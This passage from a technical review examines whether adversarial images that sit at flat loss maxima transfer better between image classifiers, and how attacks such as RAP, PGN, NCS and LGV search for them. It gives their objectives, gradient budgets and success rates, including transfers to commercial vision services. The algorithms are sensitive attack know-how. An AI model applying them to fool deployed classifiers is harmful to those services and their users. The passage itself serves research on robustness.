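κ = ‖w‖² · tr(H),

where H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to w. The factor ‖w‖² is there because curvature alone changes when the same network is written with differently scaled weights. For cross-entropy on a single image, Walter and colleagues derive

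κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · Σ p_j(1 − p_j).

The last factor measures the model's uncertainty. With ten classes, it is 0.9 if all are equally likely, 0.5 if two classes have 50% each, and about 0.02 if one class has 99%. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so a confident wrong answer gets the same low value as an equally confident right one if the features have the same size.

The main experiment attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten ℓ∞ steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Walter and colleagues report consistent results for three other architectures and for CIFAR-100. On 500 images, they also estimated the measure for the four preceding layers of a wide ResNet and saw the same rise and fall in each. In another test on CIFAR-10, a single threshold on relative sharpness separated clean from adversarial images with about 92% accuracy, so the difference is not confined to a few images.

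Adversarial training may make the valley shallower. Walter and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks are less confident, and by their formula, lower confidence means more curvature if the weights and features stay the same size. Their experiment with such a network examined how the loss rises around clean images, where the trace of H was about 1.0, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary network.

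### How an endpoint can be both flat and steep

An endpoint with almost no curvature can still be steep, as the earlier two-class calculation showed. Walter and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network, if the loss's Hessian with respect to the logits is zero, the Hessians for all earlier layers are also zero, except at kinks. An untargeted attack that leaves the model confident in a wrong class therefore ends where the cross-entropy is nearly linear. The loss still rises there as the correct class's tiny probability shrinks further.

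The table shows this for two classes. Its last column is the slope of the loss with respect to the wrong logit minus the correct logit.

| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Uncertainty, Σ p_j(1 − p_j) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.0002 | 0.9999 |

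The table's rows follow the course of the attack from top to bottom. Uncertainty rises and then falls, as in the experiment, while the slope rises throughout. At the last row, moving the image slightly so that the wrong logit's lead shrinks by 5 lowers the loss by almost 5. How far the image must move to do this depends on the layers before the logits, and relative sharpness hardly describes those layers.

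Walter and colleagues write that gradients nearly vanish in the valley, but their gradient formula gives a different result for an untargeted attack. The gradient for the weights of class j is (p_j − y_j)φ, where y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. If the model puts nearly all probability on one wrong class, the gradients for that class and for the correct class both have a length close to ‖φ‖, the largest possible.

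Gradients vanish at the end of a successful targeted attack that uses cross-entropy. The attack maximizes log p_t, where t is the target class, and this cannot rise above zero. Once p_t reaches 0.99, the slope in the two-class case is only 0.01. Such an endpoint can have little slope and little curvature, so evidence from targeted attacks may not apply to untargeted ones.

The scale of the logits also affects slope and curvature differently. If the wrong class leads by 2 logits, the slope with respect to this lead is 0.88 and the curvature is 0.10. Multiplying all logits by ten leaves every predicted label unchanged, but it makes the endpoint about eleven times sharper by slope, which rises to 10, and almost perfectly flat by curvature, which falls to about 0.0000002.

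Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by up to 100 and ran PGD again, because they thought computing the Hessian with respect to the image would take too much computation. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 93%, the same as on clean images. Adversarial examples from the unscaled network still fooled every scaled version, so the scaled networks were still vulnerable and PGD had failed to find the adversarial examples.

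They take PGD's failure on the scaled networks as evidence that flatness in the last layer extends to the image. But PGD does not need curvature, and a linear loss is the easiest kind to attack. The attack failed because large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish at the clean images, as in Croce and Hein's rescaling test. The failure is therefore evidence about the start of a run, not about whether a successful run ends at a sharp point.

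Walter and colleagues note that their theoretical argument does not cover transformers, so it does not establish whether the endpoints that Kim and colleagues computed on ImageNet are sharp.

### What follows from scoring one point

Qin and colleagues correctly point out that PGD searches for a single point with a good attack loss, without regard to the loss around it. This explains why PGD would not avoid a sharp maximum, but it gives no reason to expect PGD to reach sharp maxima more often than flat ones.

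A local search can even favour broad maxima, because more starting points often lead to them. In the earlier example with a narrow peak of height 3 at 0 and a broad peak of height 2 at 5, the lowest point between the peaks is at about 0.51. A search that starts at a random point between them and climbs in small steps reaches the narrow peak about 10% of the time and the broad one about 90%.

Restarts make the narrow peak a more likely endpoint. If the attacker runs the search 20 times and keeps the result with the highest loss, that result is the narrow peak with a probability of about 88%. The attacker selects for height, and in this example the higher peak is also the sharper one. On real networks this effect may be small, since Mądry and colleagues found that different runs on the same image reached similar final losses. Whether the slightly higher maxima are also sharper is an open question.

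Fixed steps make very narrow peaks harder to reach. On CIFAR-10, a sign step of 2/255 moves the image by up to 0.43 in ℓ2 distance, so PGD can step over a peak much narrower than that. Auto-PGD shortens its steps and could climb such a peak if it got close enough. Its average advantage on cross-entropy is small, so there is little sign that fixed steps miss many high, narrow peaks on adversarially trained models. This comparison does not measure how sharp either method's endpoints are.

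## Attacks that search for flat maxima

PGD maximizes the loss at a single point, so an attacker who wants a flat maximum has to change the objective. Several attacks published since 2022 do this by also evaluating the loss or its gradient at nearby points. Like PGD, they return a single perturbed image inside the ε-ball. The success rates below are for transfer across models, almost always on 1,000 ImageNet-type images with an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255.

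### Reverse adversarial perturbation

In reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), the attack that Qin and colleagues introduced, the score of a candidate image a is the attack loss at its worst neighbour:

maximise over a in the ε-ball: min over ‖n‖∞ ≤ ξ of L(a + n).

Each step of the attack has an inner and an outer part:

1. Start with n = 0 and take several sign steps that lower the attack loss at a + n. The result is called the reverse perturbation because it undoes part of the attack.
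2. Compute the gradient of the attack loss at a + n.
3. Move a by a sign step along that gradient and project it back onto the ε-ball.

The attacker then discards n, so it never becomes part of the finished image.

Qin and colleagues run 400 outer steps of size 2/255. The radius ξ is usually 16/255, and each outer step uses eight inner steps, also of size 2/255, which are just enough to reach the edge of the neighbourhood. The version that works best starts the inner search only after 100 ordinary outer steps. This avoids 800 gradient computations and also helps the attack, because the reverse perturbation slightly weakens it early on, when the loss on the surrogate is still low.

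The whole run takes 100 + 300 × 9 = 2,800 gradients, compared with 400 for the same number of ordinary steps. When Qin and colleagues add RAP to plain iterated FGSM in untargeted attacks, they use a radius of 12/255 and six inner steps, which lowers the total to 2,200. Qiu and colleagues count 2,500 gradients for RAP rather than 2,800, apparently because they leave out the outer gradient in the last 300 steps.

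RAP is still a local search. In the earlier example with a narrow peak at 0 and a broad peak at 5, the worst neighbour within a radius of 0.1 (the point with the lowest loss) has a higher loss at the broad peak. But a search that has reached 0.05 steps back towards the narrow peak, because its worst neighbour is at 0.15, where the loss increases in that direction.

The radius of 16/255 is also a problem for the stated aim, because it equals the budget and so puts the clean image in the neighbourhood of every point in the ε-ball. If the surrogate classifies the clean image correctly, none of these neighbourhoods can consist entirely of misclassified images. RAP's success therefore cannot come from solving its own problem exactly. Its eight inner steps find a nearby point where the attack is weaker, and the gradient there turns out to be useful.

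### Penalising the gradient norm

Ge and colleagues take a different approach in their attack, penalising gradient norm (PGN). They subtract a penalty for the steepest slope in the neighbourhood:

maximise over a in the ε-ball: L(a) − λ · max over x′ near a of ‖∇L(x′)‖2.

In practice they draw one random neighbour x′ and use it for both terms, so the objective becomes L(x′) − λ‖∇L(x′)‖2. Write g for the gradient of the loss at x′ and H for its Hessian there. The gradient of the new objective is

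g − λ · Hg/‖g‖2.

For a 299 × 299 colour image, H has about 72 billion entries. The attack needs only the product of H with one vector, however, and a second gradient is enough to estimate it. Take a short step h downhill from x′ to x* = x′ − h·g/‖g‖2, and let g* be the gradient at x*. To first order,

g* ≈ g − h · Hg/‖g‖2, so Hg/‖g‖2 ≈ (g − g*)/h.

Substituting this into the gradient of the objective gives

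g − (λ/h)(g − g*) = (1 − δ)g + δg*, where δ = λ/h.

The penalty becomes a weighted average of two gradients. Ge and colleagues found that attacks transfer best at δ = 0.5, which weights the two equally. PGN combines gradients from neighbouring points within one run, not the endpoints of different runs.

Suppose the slopes at x′ are 3 for one pixel value and 4 for another, so ‖g‖2 is 5. The loss has a curvature of 1,500 along the first value and none along the second, and h is 0.01. The downhill step changes the two values by −0.006 and −0.008. The slopes at x* are then 3 − 1,500 × 0.006 = −6 and 4, and the average gradient is (−1.5, 4). An ordinary sign step would raise both values, but PGN lowers the first because raising it would make the slope steeper.

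Where the loss is linear, g and g* are equal, so the penalty has no effect. Where they differ, the penalty changes a single sign step only for pixel values whose averaged slope has a different sign, although momentum can carry smaller differences into later steps.

In each of ten iterations, the full attack repeats this calculation at 20 random neighbours, with changes of up to 48/255 in each pixel value, and averages the results. It then adds momentum as in MI-FGSM and takes a sign step. This requires 10 × 20 × 2 = 400 gradients in total. On one graphics card, a batch of ten images took 30 seconds with PGN and 207 seconds with RAP. The ratio of these times is close to the ratio of the two attacks' gradient counts.

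The approximation works almost as well as an exact Hessian-vector product. Ge and colleagues tested both with iterated FGSM on Inception-v3, using four other networks as targets.

| Version | Average success on four targets | Time for 1,000 images | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 30.1% | 52 s | 1,631 MiB |
| With the exact product | 40.5% | 470 s | 7,887 MiB |
| With two gradients | 39.2% | 96 s | 1,631 MiB |

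The published algorithm divides the downhill step by the gradient's ℓ1 norm, whereas the derivation uses the ℓ2 norm. With h = 1.6/255, the published step would change each pixel value by about 0.00000002 on average, which is close to the rounding error of 32-bit numbers. The choice of h clearly affected the results, so the experiments probably used a larger step than the published formula implies.

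### Later variants

Qiu and colleagues' neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS) is an early version of the attack now called maximin expected flatness. Its score is the average loss over 20 neighbours minus λ times the standard deviation of those losses. The researchers noticed that the losses of randomly drawn neighbours become more similar as the search goes on, so the standard deviation term comes to contribute little. NCS therefore moves each neighbour by up to 0.15ε per pixel value towards a lower score.

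Finding that place exactly would require more gradients. NCS instead estimates the direction from gradients computed in the previous two steps, so it needs only 10 × 20 = 200 in total. The estimate is rough because the attack draws new neighbours at every step, so the old gradients belong to different points. Qiu and colleagues report that the estimated and true gradients still point in similar directions.

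The standard deviation penalty probably contributes little to the attack. NCS sets the penalty's weight, λ, to the step size divided by the number of steps, which is about 0.0006 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the sampled losses had a standard deviation of 1, the penalty would lower the score by only 0.0006. In practice, NCS mostly maximises the average loss at neighbours it has made worse.

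The 2025 dual-order attack by Zhang and colleagues penalises the weighted sum of worst drop and largest gradient described earlier. It approximates this objective, corrects for gradient sign changes that can occur along the way, and draws more varied neighbours in its inner loop. Zhang and colleagues report that it transfers better than six earlier attacks when tested on the ImageNet-type images. They also tested it on Baidu's commercial image-recognition service.

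*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) uses gradients to guide the choice of neighbours. It notes that putting too much weight on flatness can lead an attack to a point whose loss is too low to fool any model. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) looks for a perturbation that lies in a flat region for every model in a varied set of surrogates. Its method transferred better than versions that used RAP's way of finding flat regions on the same set, and an ablation supported keeping its sharpness penalty.

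### How well the attacks transfer

Ge and colleagues ran iterated FGSM on Inception-v3, where it succeeded on every image. On six other networks, its success rate ranged from 5.0% to 28.1%. When they replaced its gradient with PGN's average of two gradients, without any random neighbours, the range was 6.1% to 33.1%.

The complete attacks do much better, as the next table shows for three targets, again with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. VMI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM are versions of MI-FGSM that also use gradients from nearby points but have no flatness penalty. VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient using how gradients varied among neighbouring points in the previous step, and EMI-FGSM averages gradients at several points along the previous direction. The success rates come from Ge and colleagues, and the gradient counts for VMI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM come from Qiu and colleagues.

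| Attack | Gradients per image | Inception-v4 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 51.0% | 10.9% | 18.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | 200 | 74.8% | 25.0% | 28.4% |
| EMI-FGSM | 110 | 80.7% | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| RAP | about 2,800 | 84.5% | 31.9% | 35.2% |
| PGN | 400 | 90.6% | 45.3% | 44.7% |

In Qiu and colleagues' own experiments, NCS reached 91.2% on Inception-v4 and 51.9% on the adversarially trained network. PGN reached 90.6% and 45.3%, the same rates as in the table.

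Combining PGN with DIM, an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, raised the average success rate over the same six target networks to 81.4%, from 72.8% for PGN alone and 47.0% for DIM alone. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, MI-FGSM succeeded on 41.9% of images, RAP on 66.3% and PGN on 73.0%.

RAP's benefit depends strongly on the surrogate. Qin and colleagues added RAP with the late start to iterated FGSM and MI-FGSM, and ran every attack for 400 outer steps.

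| Surrogate and target | Iterated FGSM | With RAP | MI-FGSM | With RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 79.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 96.1% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 34.6% | 57.2% | 50.3% | 77.4% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 53.7% | 54.2% | 62.5% | 76.4% |
| VGG-16 to Inception-v3 | 22.0% | 24.9% | 30.0% | 42.2% |

With VGG-16 as the source network, RAP adds almost nothing to iterated FGSM but 12 to 14 points to MI-FGSM. If iterated FGSM transferred poorly from this network mainly because its endpoints were sharp, RAP should have helped it more, unless RAP failed to find flatter endpoints.

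Targeted attacks transfer far less often. From ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, RAP raised the success rate of iterated FGSM from 0.1% to 0.7%. A much stronger attack combines momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing that mimics shifted copies of the image, and RAP raised its success rate from 10.9% to 33.2%. Qin and colleagues also attacked 500 images using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and submitted them to Google's Cloud Vision service. The target class appeared among the ten returned labels for 342 images with RAP and 232 without it.

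### Vision transformers and defended models

Vision transformers are harder targets for perturbations computed on convolutional networks. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, PGN's success rate was 44.7% on ViT, 53.2% on PiT and 64.5% on Swin, all transformers. An ensemble of surrogates helps considerably. Qin and colleagues' combined attack, run on ResNet-50 alone, fooled ViT on 27.9% of images without RAP and 42.7% with it. Averaging the logits of four convolutional networks raised these rates to 46.2% and 73.2%. Targeted attacks using the same four networks made ViT predict the intended class on only 2.8% of images without RAP and 12.7% with it.

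The gain from searching for flat maxima varies widely across defended models. The table shows results for the same combined attack, computed on a different ensemble of four networks.

| Defended model | Without RAP | With RAP |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | 68.1% | 86.5% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 50.9% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks | 42.5% | 59.5% |
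| ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 | 32.4% | 34.4% |
| ResNet-152 with feature denoising, trained at 16/255 | 44.1% | 44.4% |

The last two models were trained against multi-step ℓ∞ attacks like the one used here, and RAP gains at most two points on them. Some of their errors may also be on images that they would misclassify without an attack. Qin and colleagues suggest that feature denoising smooths the decision boundary, so that a perturbation of 16/255 is too small to leave certain local optima. When they raised the budget to 20/255, RAP's gain on the feature-denoising model grew from 0.3 to 2.4 points, which fits the suggestion but does not test it directly.

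RAP also lost most of its benefit when a defence cleaned the image before classifying it. Qin and colleagues placed a neural purifier in front of four adversarially trained models, and across three combined attacks RAP changed the success rate by −0.4 to +2.0 points.

Two papers report conflicting results against randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Qiu and colleagues found success rates of 59.6% for PGN and 59.7% for NCS, well below the 71.8% for EMI-FGSM. Ge and colleagues used an ensemble of three surrogates and found that PGN succeeded more often than EMI-FGSM, at 45.2% compared with 38.8%. PGN's advantage on undefended models therefore doesn't carry over reliably to this defence.

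Published comparisons with RAP also need caution. Ge and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both ran RAP on Inception-v3 for 400 steps with a late start at step 100, and tested it on an adversarially trained Inception-v3. The success rate was 56.9% in the first paper and 16.3% in the second. The reported step sizes differ slightly (2/255 and 1.6/255), but this is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap. PGN scored about 65% in both papers, so its lead over RAP on that target was about 8 points in the first and 49 in the second.

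### Do extra gradients explain the gains?

MI-FGSM computes 10 gradients per image and PGN computes 400, so comparing them is weak evidence about flatness. Qiu and colleagues came closer to equal budgets by giving VMI-FGSM, EMI-FGSM and NCS 200 gradients each. The attacks' success rates in transferring from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 were 75.2%, 82.5% and 91.2%. RAP used far more gradients but reached only 74.2%, so the way an attack uses its gradients evidently matters more than their number.

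More iterations would not have helped RAP's baselines much either. In targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, the attack with random resizing succeeded on 1.7% of images after 200 steps and 1.5% after 400. Adding RAP raised its success rate to 10.1%.

Qin and colleagues also compared two attacks that use similar numbers of gradients, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The first was the combined targeted attack with its gradient averaged over ten random resizings per step, which takes 4,000 gradients in total. The second was RAP without the late start, which takes 3,600.

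| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined attack | 74.9% | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Averaged over ten resizings | 76.9% | 66.9% | 11.2% |
| With RAP | 78.2% | 72.9% | 28.3% |
| With both | 86.1% | 79.5% | 32.8% |

Averaging over resized copies doesn't explain RAP's gain here, especially on Inception-v3. In untargeted attacks, however, VMI-FGSM's gradient correction improves the success rate almost as much as RAP does, without penalising sharpness. It raised the combined attack's success rate on Inception-v3 from 85.7% to 95.8%, while RAP raised it to 96.9%.

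### What averaging over neighbours contributes

PGN adds a second gradient, which implements the penalty, and an average over 20 neighbours. Experiments by Ge and colleagues let us separate the effects of these two additions. The table gives average success rates on the six other networks, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 17.4% |
| Iterated FGSM with the second gradient | 20.4% |
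| MI-FGSM | 33.9% |
| MI-FGSM with the second gradient | 37.7% |
| MI-FGSM with the second gradient and 20 neighbours (PGN) | 72.8% |

The penalty on its own adds three or four points. The neighbours add another 35.

A test with a shorter downhill step supports this reading. Ge and colleagues shortened the step h from about 0.006 to 0.00001, which made the two gradients almost the same and left the penalty with practically no effect. PGN's success rate on Inception-v4 fell from 91.6% to 85.3%. They write that the attack degrades to MI-FGSM in this case, but it still averages the gradient over neighbours. This averaging accounts for most of PGN's advantage, since MI-FGSM reaches only 51.0%.

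This averaging can itself favour flat maxima. The mean of the gradients at random neighbours estimates the gradient of the average loss in the neighbourhood, so the attack climbs a smoothed version of the loss. In the example with two peaks, uniform noise between −1 and 1 gives an average loss of 0.38 around the narrow peak and 1.71 around the broad one. With noise between −0.1 and 0.1, the averages are 2.57 and just under 2, so the narrow peak is still higher after smoothing. Smoothing may therefore explain why PGN works best with a neighbourhood three times as wide as the budget.

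Averaging over neighbours could also improve transfer without making the endpoint flatter. Noise of up to 48/255 hides fine detail in the image, so the parts of the gradient that depend on exact pixel values tend to cancel, leaving those that depend on coarser features. If other networks rely on the same coarse features, the perturbation will transfer better.

The size of the perturbation may also explain part of the gain from averaging and part of the gain from momentum. PGN and MI-FGSM take ten steps of 1.6/255, which may not use the full budget, as in the earlier comparison with FGSM. If the step directions were random, the typical change would be about 5/255. A steadier gradient changes direction less often, so the attack uses more of the budget. This explanation applies much less to Qin and colleagues' comparisons, because 400 steps of 2/255 are enough for every attack to reach the limits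 of the budget.

In targeted attacks, RAP may improve transfer by counteracting a vanishing gradient. The cross-entropy gradient vanishes as the attack succeeds, but RAP computes its gradient at a neighbour where the attack is weaker and the gradient is larger. Qin and colleagues tested the combined attack with cross-entropy and with the logit loss, which raises the target's logit directly and whose gradient doesn't vanish this way. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, RAP without the late start raised the success rate from 45.5% to 78.3% with cross-entropy, but only from 74.9% to 78.2% with the logit loss. On VGG-16, the rate rose from 29.8% to 70.5% with cross-entropy and from 62.8% to 72.9% with the logit loss.

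On these two targets, RAP gives almost the same results with either loss, so most of its large gain with cross-entropy probably comes from restoring a useful gradient. On Inception-v3, RAP raised the rate from 4.5% to 21.3% with cross-entropy and from 10.9% to 28.3% with the logit loss. The gain is about 17 points with either loss, so a vanishing gradient can't explain it.

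## Whether sharpness explains poor transfer between models

The usual explanation of poor transfer treats the target's loss as a slightly displaced copy of the surrogate's. Qin and colleagues use this idea to motivate their attack, and Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *LGV*, call it the surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis. It explains why PGD endpoints transfer poorly only if four premises hold:

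1. Around the endpoint, the target's loss has the same shape as the surrogate's, moved sideways by some displacement u.
2. The displacement is large compared with the width of a sharp peak and small compared with the width of a flat one.
3. PGD stops at sharp peaks even though the ε-ball also contains flat ones.
4. The flat peaks are high enough to fool the target.

The earlier example, with a narrow peak of height 3 and a broad peak of height 2, illustrates the argument. The table gives the target's loss at the two old peak positions after the peaks shift.

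| Displacement | At the narrow peak | At the broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 2.65 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 1.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 1.91 |

At a displacement of 0.3, the narrow peak has lost almost all its height and the broad one less than 5%. But the narrow peak is the better choice for small displacements, so the argument holds only if there is a minimum displacement as well as a difference in width. The fourth premise also matters because, with ten classes, a loss of 3 guarantees a wrong label but a loss of 2 doesn't.

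The third premise is doubtful because the evidence on whether PGD endpoints are sharp is mixed. The first premise deserves as much attention because the rest of the argument depends on it.

### When a change of model acts like a shift of the image

Suppose two networks differ only in their first layer, which multiplies the image x by a matrix W in the surrogate and by W + ΔW in the target. If some u satisfies Wu = ΔWx, then

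(W + ΔW)x = W(x + u),

and the target gives x exactly the scores that the surrogate gives x + u. When W is square and invertible, u = W⁻¹ΔWx always exists.

For example, if every first-layer weight is 1% larger in the target, then u = 0.01x, which brightens the image by 1%. For a CIFAR-10 image with all values at 0.5, this shift has an ℓ2 norm of 0.28, more than half the usual ℓ2 budget. Its ℓ∞ norm is 1.3/255, about a sixth of the usual ℓ∞ budget. The size of a displacement relative to the budget therefore depends on the norm as well as the models.

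The equation often has no exact solution. The first layer of a ResNet-50 turns the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image into 802,816 values, so ΔWx will usually contain a part that no change to the image can reproduce. When u does exist, it depends on x, so the target's loss is a copy of the surrogate's that is slightly stretched as well as shifted. The stretching matters little within a small ball if W⁻¹ΔW is small. Changes to later layers move the network's internal features, possibly in ways that no change to the image can reproduce.

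Networks with different architectures don't have corresponding weights to compare. Their losses may still resemble each other because the networks learned the same task, but the algebra gives no reason to expect one to be a displaced copy of the other. Gubri and colleagues accept this limit and consider the assumption most reasonable for two networks with the same architecture or architectures from the same family.

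This gap is easy to overlook because some researchers define flatness by changes to the model. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* describes flat maxima as regions where small changes to the model's parameters hardly affect the loss. The attacks it cites as examples, RAP and PGN, search for regions where small changes to the image hardly affect the loss. The two descriptions match only if each change to the parameters corresponds to a change to the image.

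Even an exact displacement may do little harm at a steep endpoint. The worst drop occurs when u points in the most damaging direction, and there is no obvious reason for the difference between two models to point that way. On a linear loss with gradient g, a displacement in a random direction has very little effect, just as random noise does. Any displacement of a linear loss also changes the loss of every perturbation in the ball by the same amount, g·u, so the ℓ∞ corner that is best for a linear surrogate is still best for the displaced target, however steeply the loss falls around it.

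### The analogy with flat minima in training

Ge and colleagues assume that flat maxima transfer better, by analogy with training. A transfer attacker adjusts a perturbation on a known model so that it also works on new models, much as a training algorithm adjusts a network's weights on known examples so that they also work on new examples. In training, the loss on new data resembles a slightly shifted version of the loss on the training data, so the loss at a flat minimum should rise less when the data change.

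Their gradient penalty improves transfer slightly on its own, which fits the analogy, but the analogy is weaker than it looks.

Researchers still dispute the link between flatness and generalisation in training itself. *Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites Dinh and colleagues (2017), who showed that networks at sharp minima can perform well on new data, and Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), who found no strong correlation between flatness and generalisation, particularly in large networks.

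Part of that dispute doesn't apply to sharpness with respect to the image. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's changes the curvature with respect to the weights but leaves every output unchanged, so a network can look sharp or flat in weight space without behaving any differently. This rescaling doesn't affect sharpness with respect to the image, because the loss at every image stays the same. Sharpness with respect to the image does still depend on the scale of the logits.

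The sample sizes also differ greatly. A network trains on thousands or millions of examples, whereas an attacker with one surrogate has a training set of one model. Results about generalisation also usually assume that the training and test examples come from the same distribution. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* notes that a ResNet-50 surrogate and a vision-transformer target break this assumption, because their architectures and training methods differ.

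### LGV and the plane through three points

LGV (large geometric vicinity) changes the surrogate instead of the attack's objective. Gubri and colleagues trained an already trained ResNet-50 for a few more epochs at a high, constant learning rate, saving the weights four times per epoch. They then ran iterated FGSM, computing each step's gradient on a different set of saved weights. They tested the perturbations on 2,000 ImageNet images that all eight target models classified correctly. The table gives the success rates on four of the targets.

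| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45.3% | 17.5% | 16.6% | 5.3% |
| Original with random noise on the weights | 60.6% | 22.9% | 22.7% | 6.6% |
| One network with the average LGV weights | 84.9% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 12.2% |
| The same network with random noise on the weights | 90.2% | 49.9% | 47.4% | 13.5% |
| LGV | 95.4% | 69.3% | 67.8% | 25.3% |

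The saved networks are flatter in weight space than the original. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights was 558 for the original network, 168 on average for the saved networks, and 30 for the network made by averaging their weights.

To find out whether flatter weights also produce flatter endpoints, Gubri and colleagues examined a plane through three points: the clean image x, an endpoint a₁ computed with LGV and an endpoint a₂ computed on the original network. The first axis runs from x to a₁. The second is the part of a₂ − x that is perpendicular to the first:

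v = (a₂ − x) − [⟨a₂ − x, a₁ − x⟩ / ‖a₁ − x‖²] (a₁ − x).

The attack was in ℓ2, so the ball meets this plane in a disk of radius ε. The losses of surrogates and targets on the plane were averaged over 500 images. The LGV loss was much smoother than that of the original network, whose maxima were very sharp, and the LGV endpoints lay in a wide region of high loss. The contours of the ResNet-50 target looked like the LGV contours, but shifted.

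This is the most direct evidence for the displacement argument, and it covers 500 images, far more than the handful in most loss plots. However, the LGV surface is an average over many networks. Averaging smooths out peaks that only one network has, so we would expect a wider region even if the individual networks were no flatter. The plane also contains only two of the image's 150,528 dimensions, and the endpoints determine which two. If the LGV endpoint transfers better, the target's loss must tend to be higher on that side of the plane, which can look like a shift regardless of why the endpoint transfers better.

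Another result in the same paper shows that flatness isn't enough. The saved networks transfer less well individually, although each has a flatter loss than the original. Gubri and colleagues conclude that other factors contribute, and they stress the variety of the saved weights. They took the saved weights of a second, independently trained network, subtracted their average from each, and added the differences to the first network's average weights. This surrogate transferred 8.6 points better on average than one made by adding random noise to the same average weights. The directions in which the weights vary therefore matter as well as the flatness of the region.

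### Surrogates with flat weights

Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, studied single surrogates instead of collections. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and, after every epoch, tested how well attacks on it transferred to ten other networks. For each target, transfer peaked between epochs 51 and 55, just after they cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 50. The sharpness of the loss with respect to the weights dropped at the same time. As training continued, sharpness slowly rose and transfer declined.

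The timing alone doesn't show that sharpness was the cause, because a lower learning rate changes the network in many ways. Gubri and colleagues therefore also trained surrogates with methods designed to find weights around which the loss is flat, mainly sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each training step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the original weights using the gradient computed there. The usual ρ is 0.05, but adversarial examples transferred best from surrogates trained with a ρ of 0.3.

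The larger SAM radius improved transfer but made the network less accurate on clean images. A ResNet-18 on ImageNet reached 69.84% accuracy after ordinary training, 70.29% with the usual radius and 67.89% with the larger one, so the better transfer can't simply be a side effect of a better fit to the data. Stronger weight decay, another common regularizer, made transfer worse.

The next table compares ordinary training with large-radius SAM for a ResNet-50 surrogate on ImageNet. It gives average attack success on ten target models at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

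| Surrogate training | Iterated FGSM | MI-FGSM | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 26.8% | 26.2% |
| SAM with a radius of 0.3 | 48.8% | 59.6% | 56.2% |

SAM adds about 31 points to iterated FGSM, whereas RAP, which looks for flat maxima around the image, adds about 8. On the SAM surrogate, RAP still adds about 7 points. If flat weights helped mainly by making the endpoints flatter, RAP's gain should have shrunk more. Gubri and colleagues also think that the two methods do different things, with SAM finding more generic representations and RAP keeping the perturbation from overfitting to one representation.

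MI-FGSM did slightly better than RAP on both surrogates, although MI-FGSM has no term that rewards flatness. These results support the idea that flat weights make better surrogates. They provide much less evidence about sharpness around the perturbed image, since the two kinds of sharpness can change in opposite directions.

### Correlations across attacks

Qiu and colleagues report the most striking numbers linking flat endpoints to better transfer. The rank correlations between sharpness and transfer are −0.92 and −0.90 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and −1 and −0.87 with Inception-v3. A correlation of −1 means that ranking the attacks from flattest to sharpest also ranks them from best to worst transfer.

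Each data point in these correlations is one attack, so testing more images would make each attack's average more precise but would not add data points. Qiu and colleagues compare nine attacks, their own and eight earlier ones, and a coefficient of −0.92 is impossible with fewer than nine untied ranks.

The attacks are also closely related, since most extend MI-FGSM and several average gradients over nearby points. This averaging may improve transfer for reasons other than flatness, so the correlation could be strong even if flatness had no effect on transfer. Rank correlations also don't reflect the size of the differences, which can be small, as it was between the standard deviations of NCS and MI-FGSM.

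A more informative test would compare individual endpoints from the same attack and surrogate. If flatness improves transfer, flatter endpoints should fool the target more often than sharper ones with the same surrogate loss and perturbation size.

### A bound with slope and curvature

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical basis for the link between flatness and transfer needs more work. Fan and colleagues try to supply one. Let a = x + δ, and let D(a) be the target's loss at a minus the surrogate's. For small perturbations, their theorem bounds the average of D(a)² over images by the average of the sum of three terms:

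- D(x)² + C‖δ‖²‖∇D(x)‖², which measures how much the models differ on the clean image;
- (1 + C)‖δ‖²‖∇L(a)‖², which contains the surrogate's slope at the endpoint;
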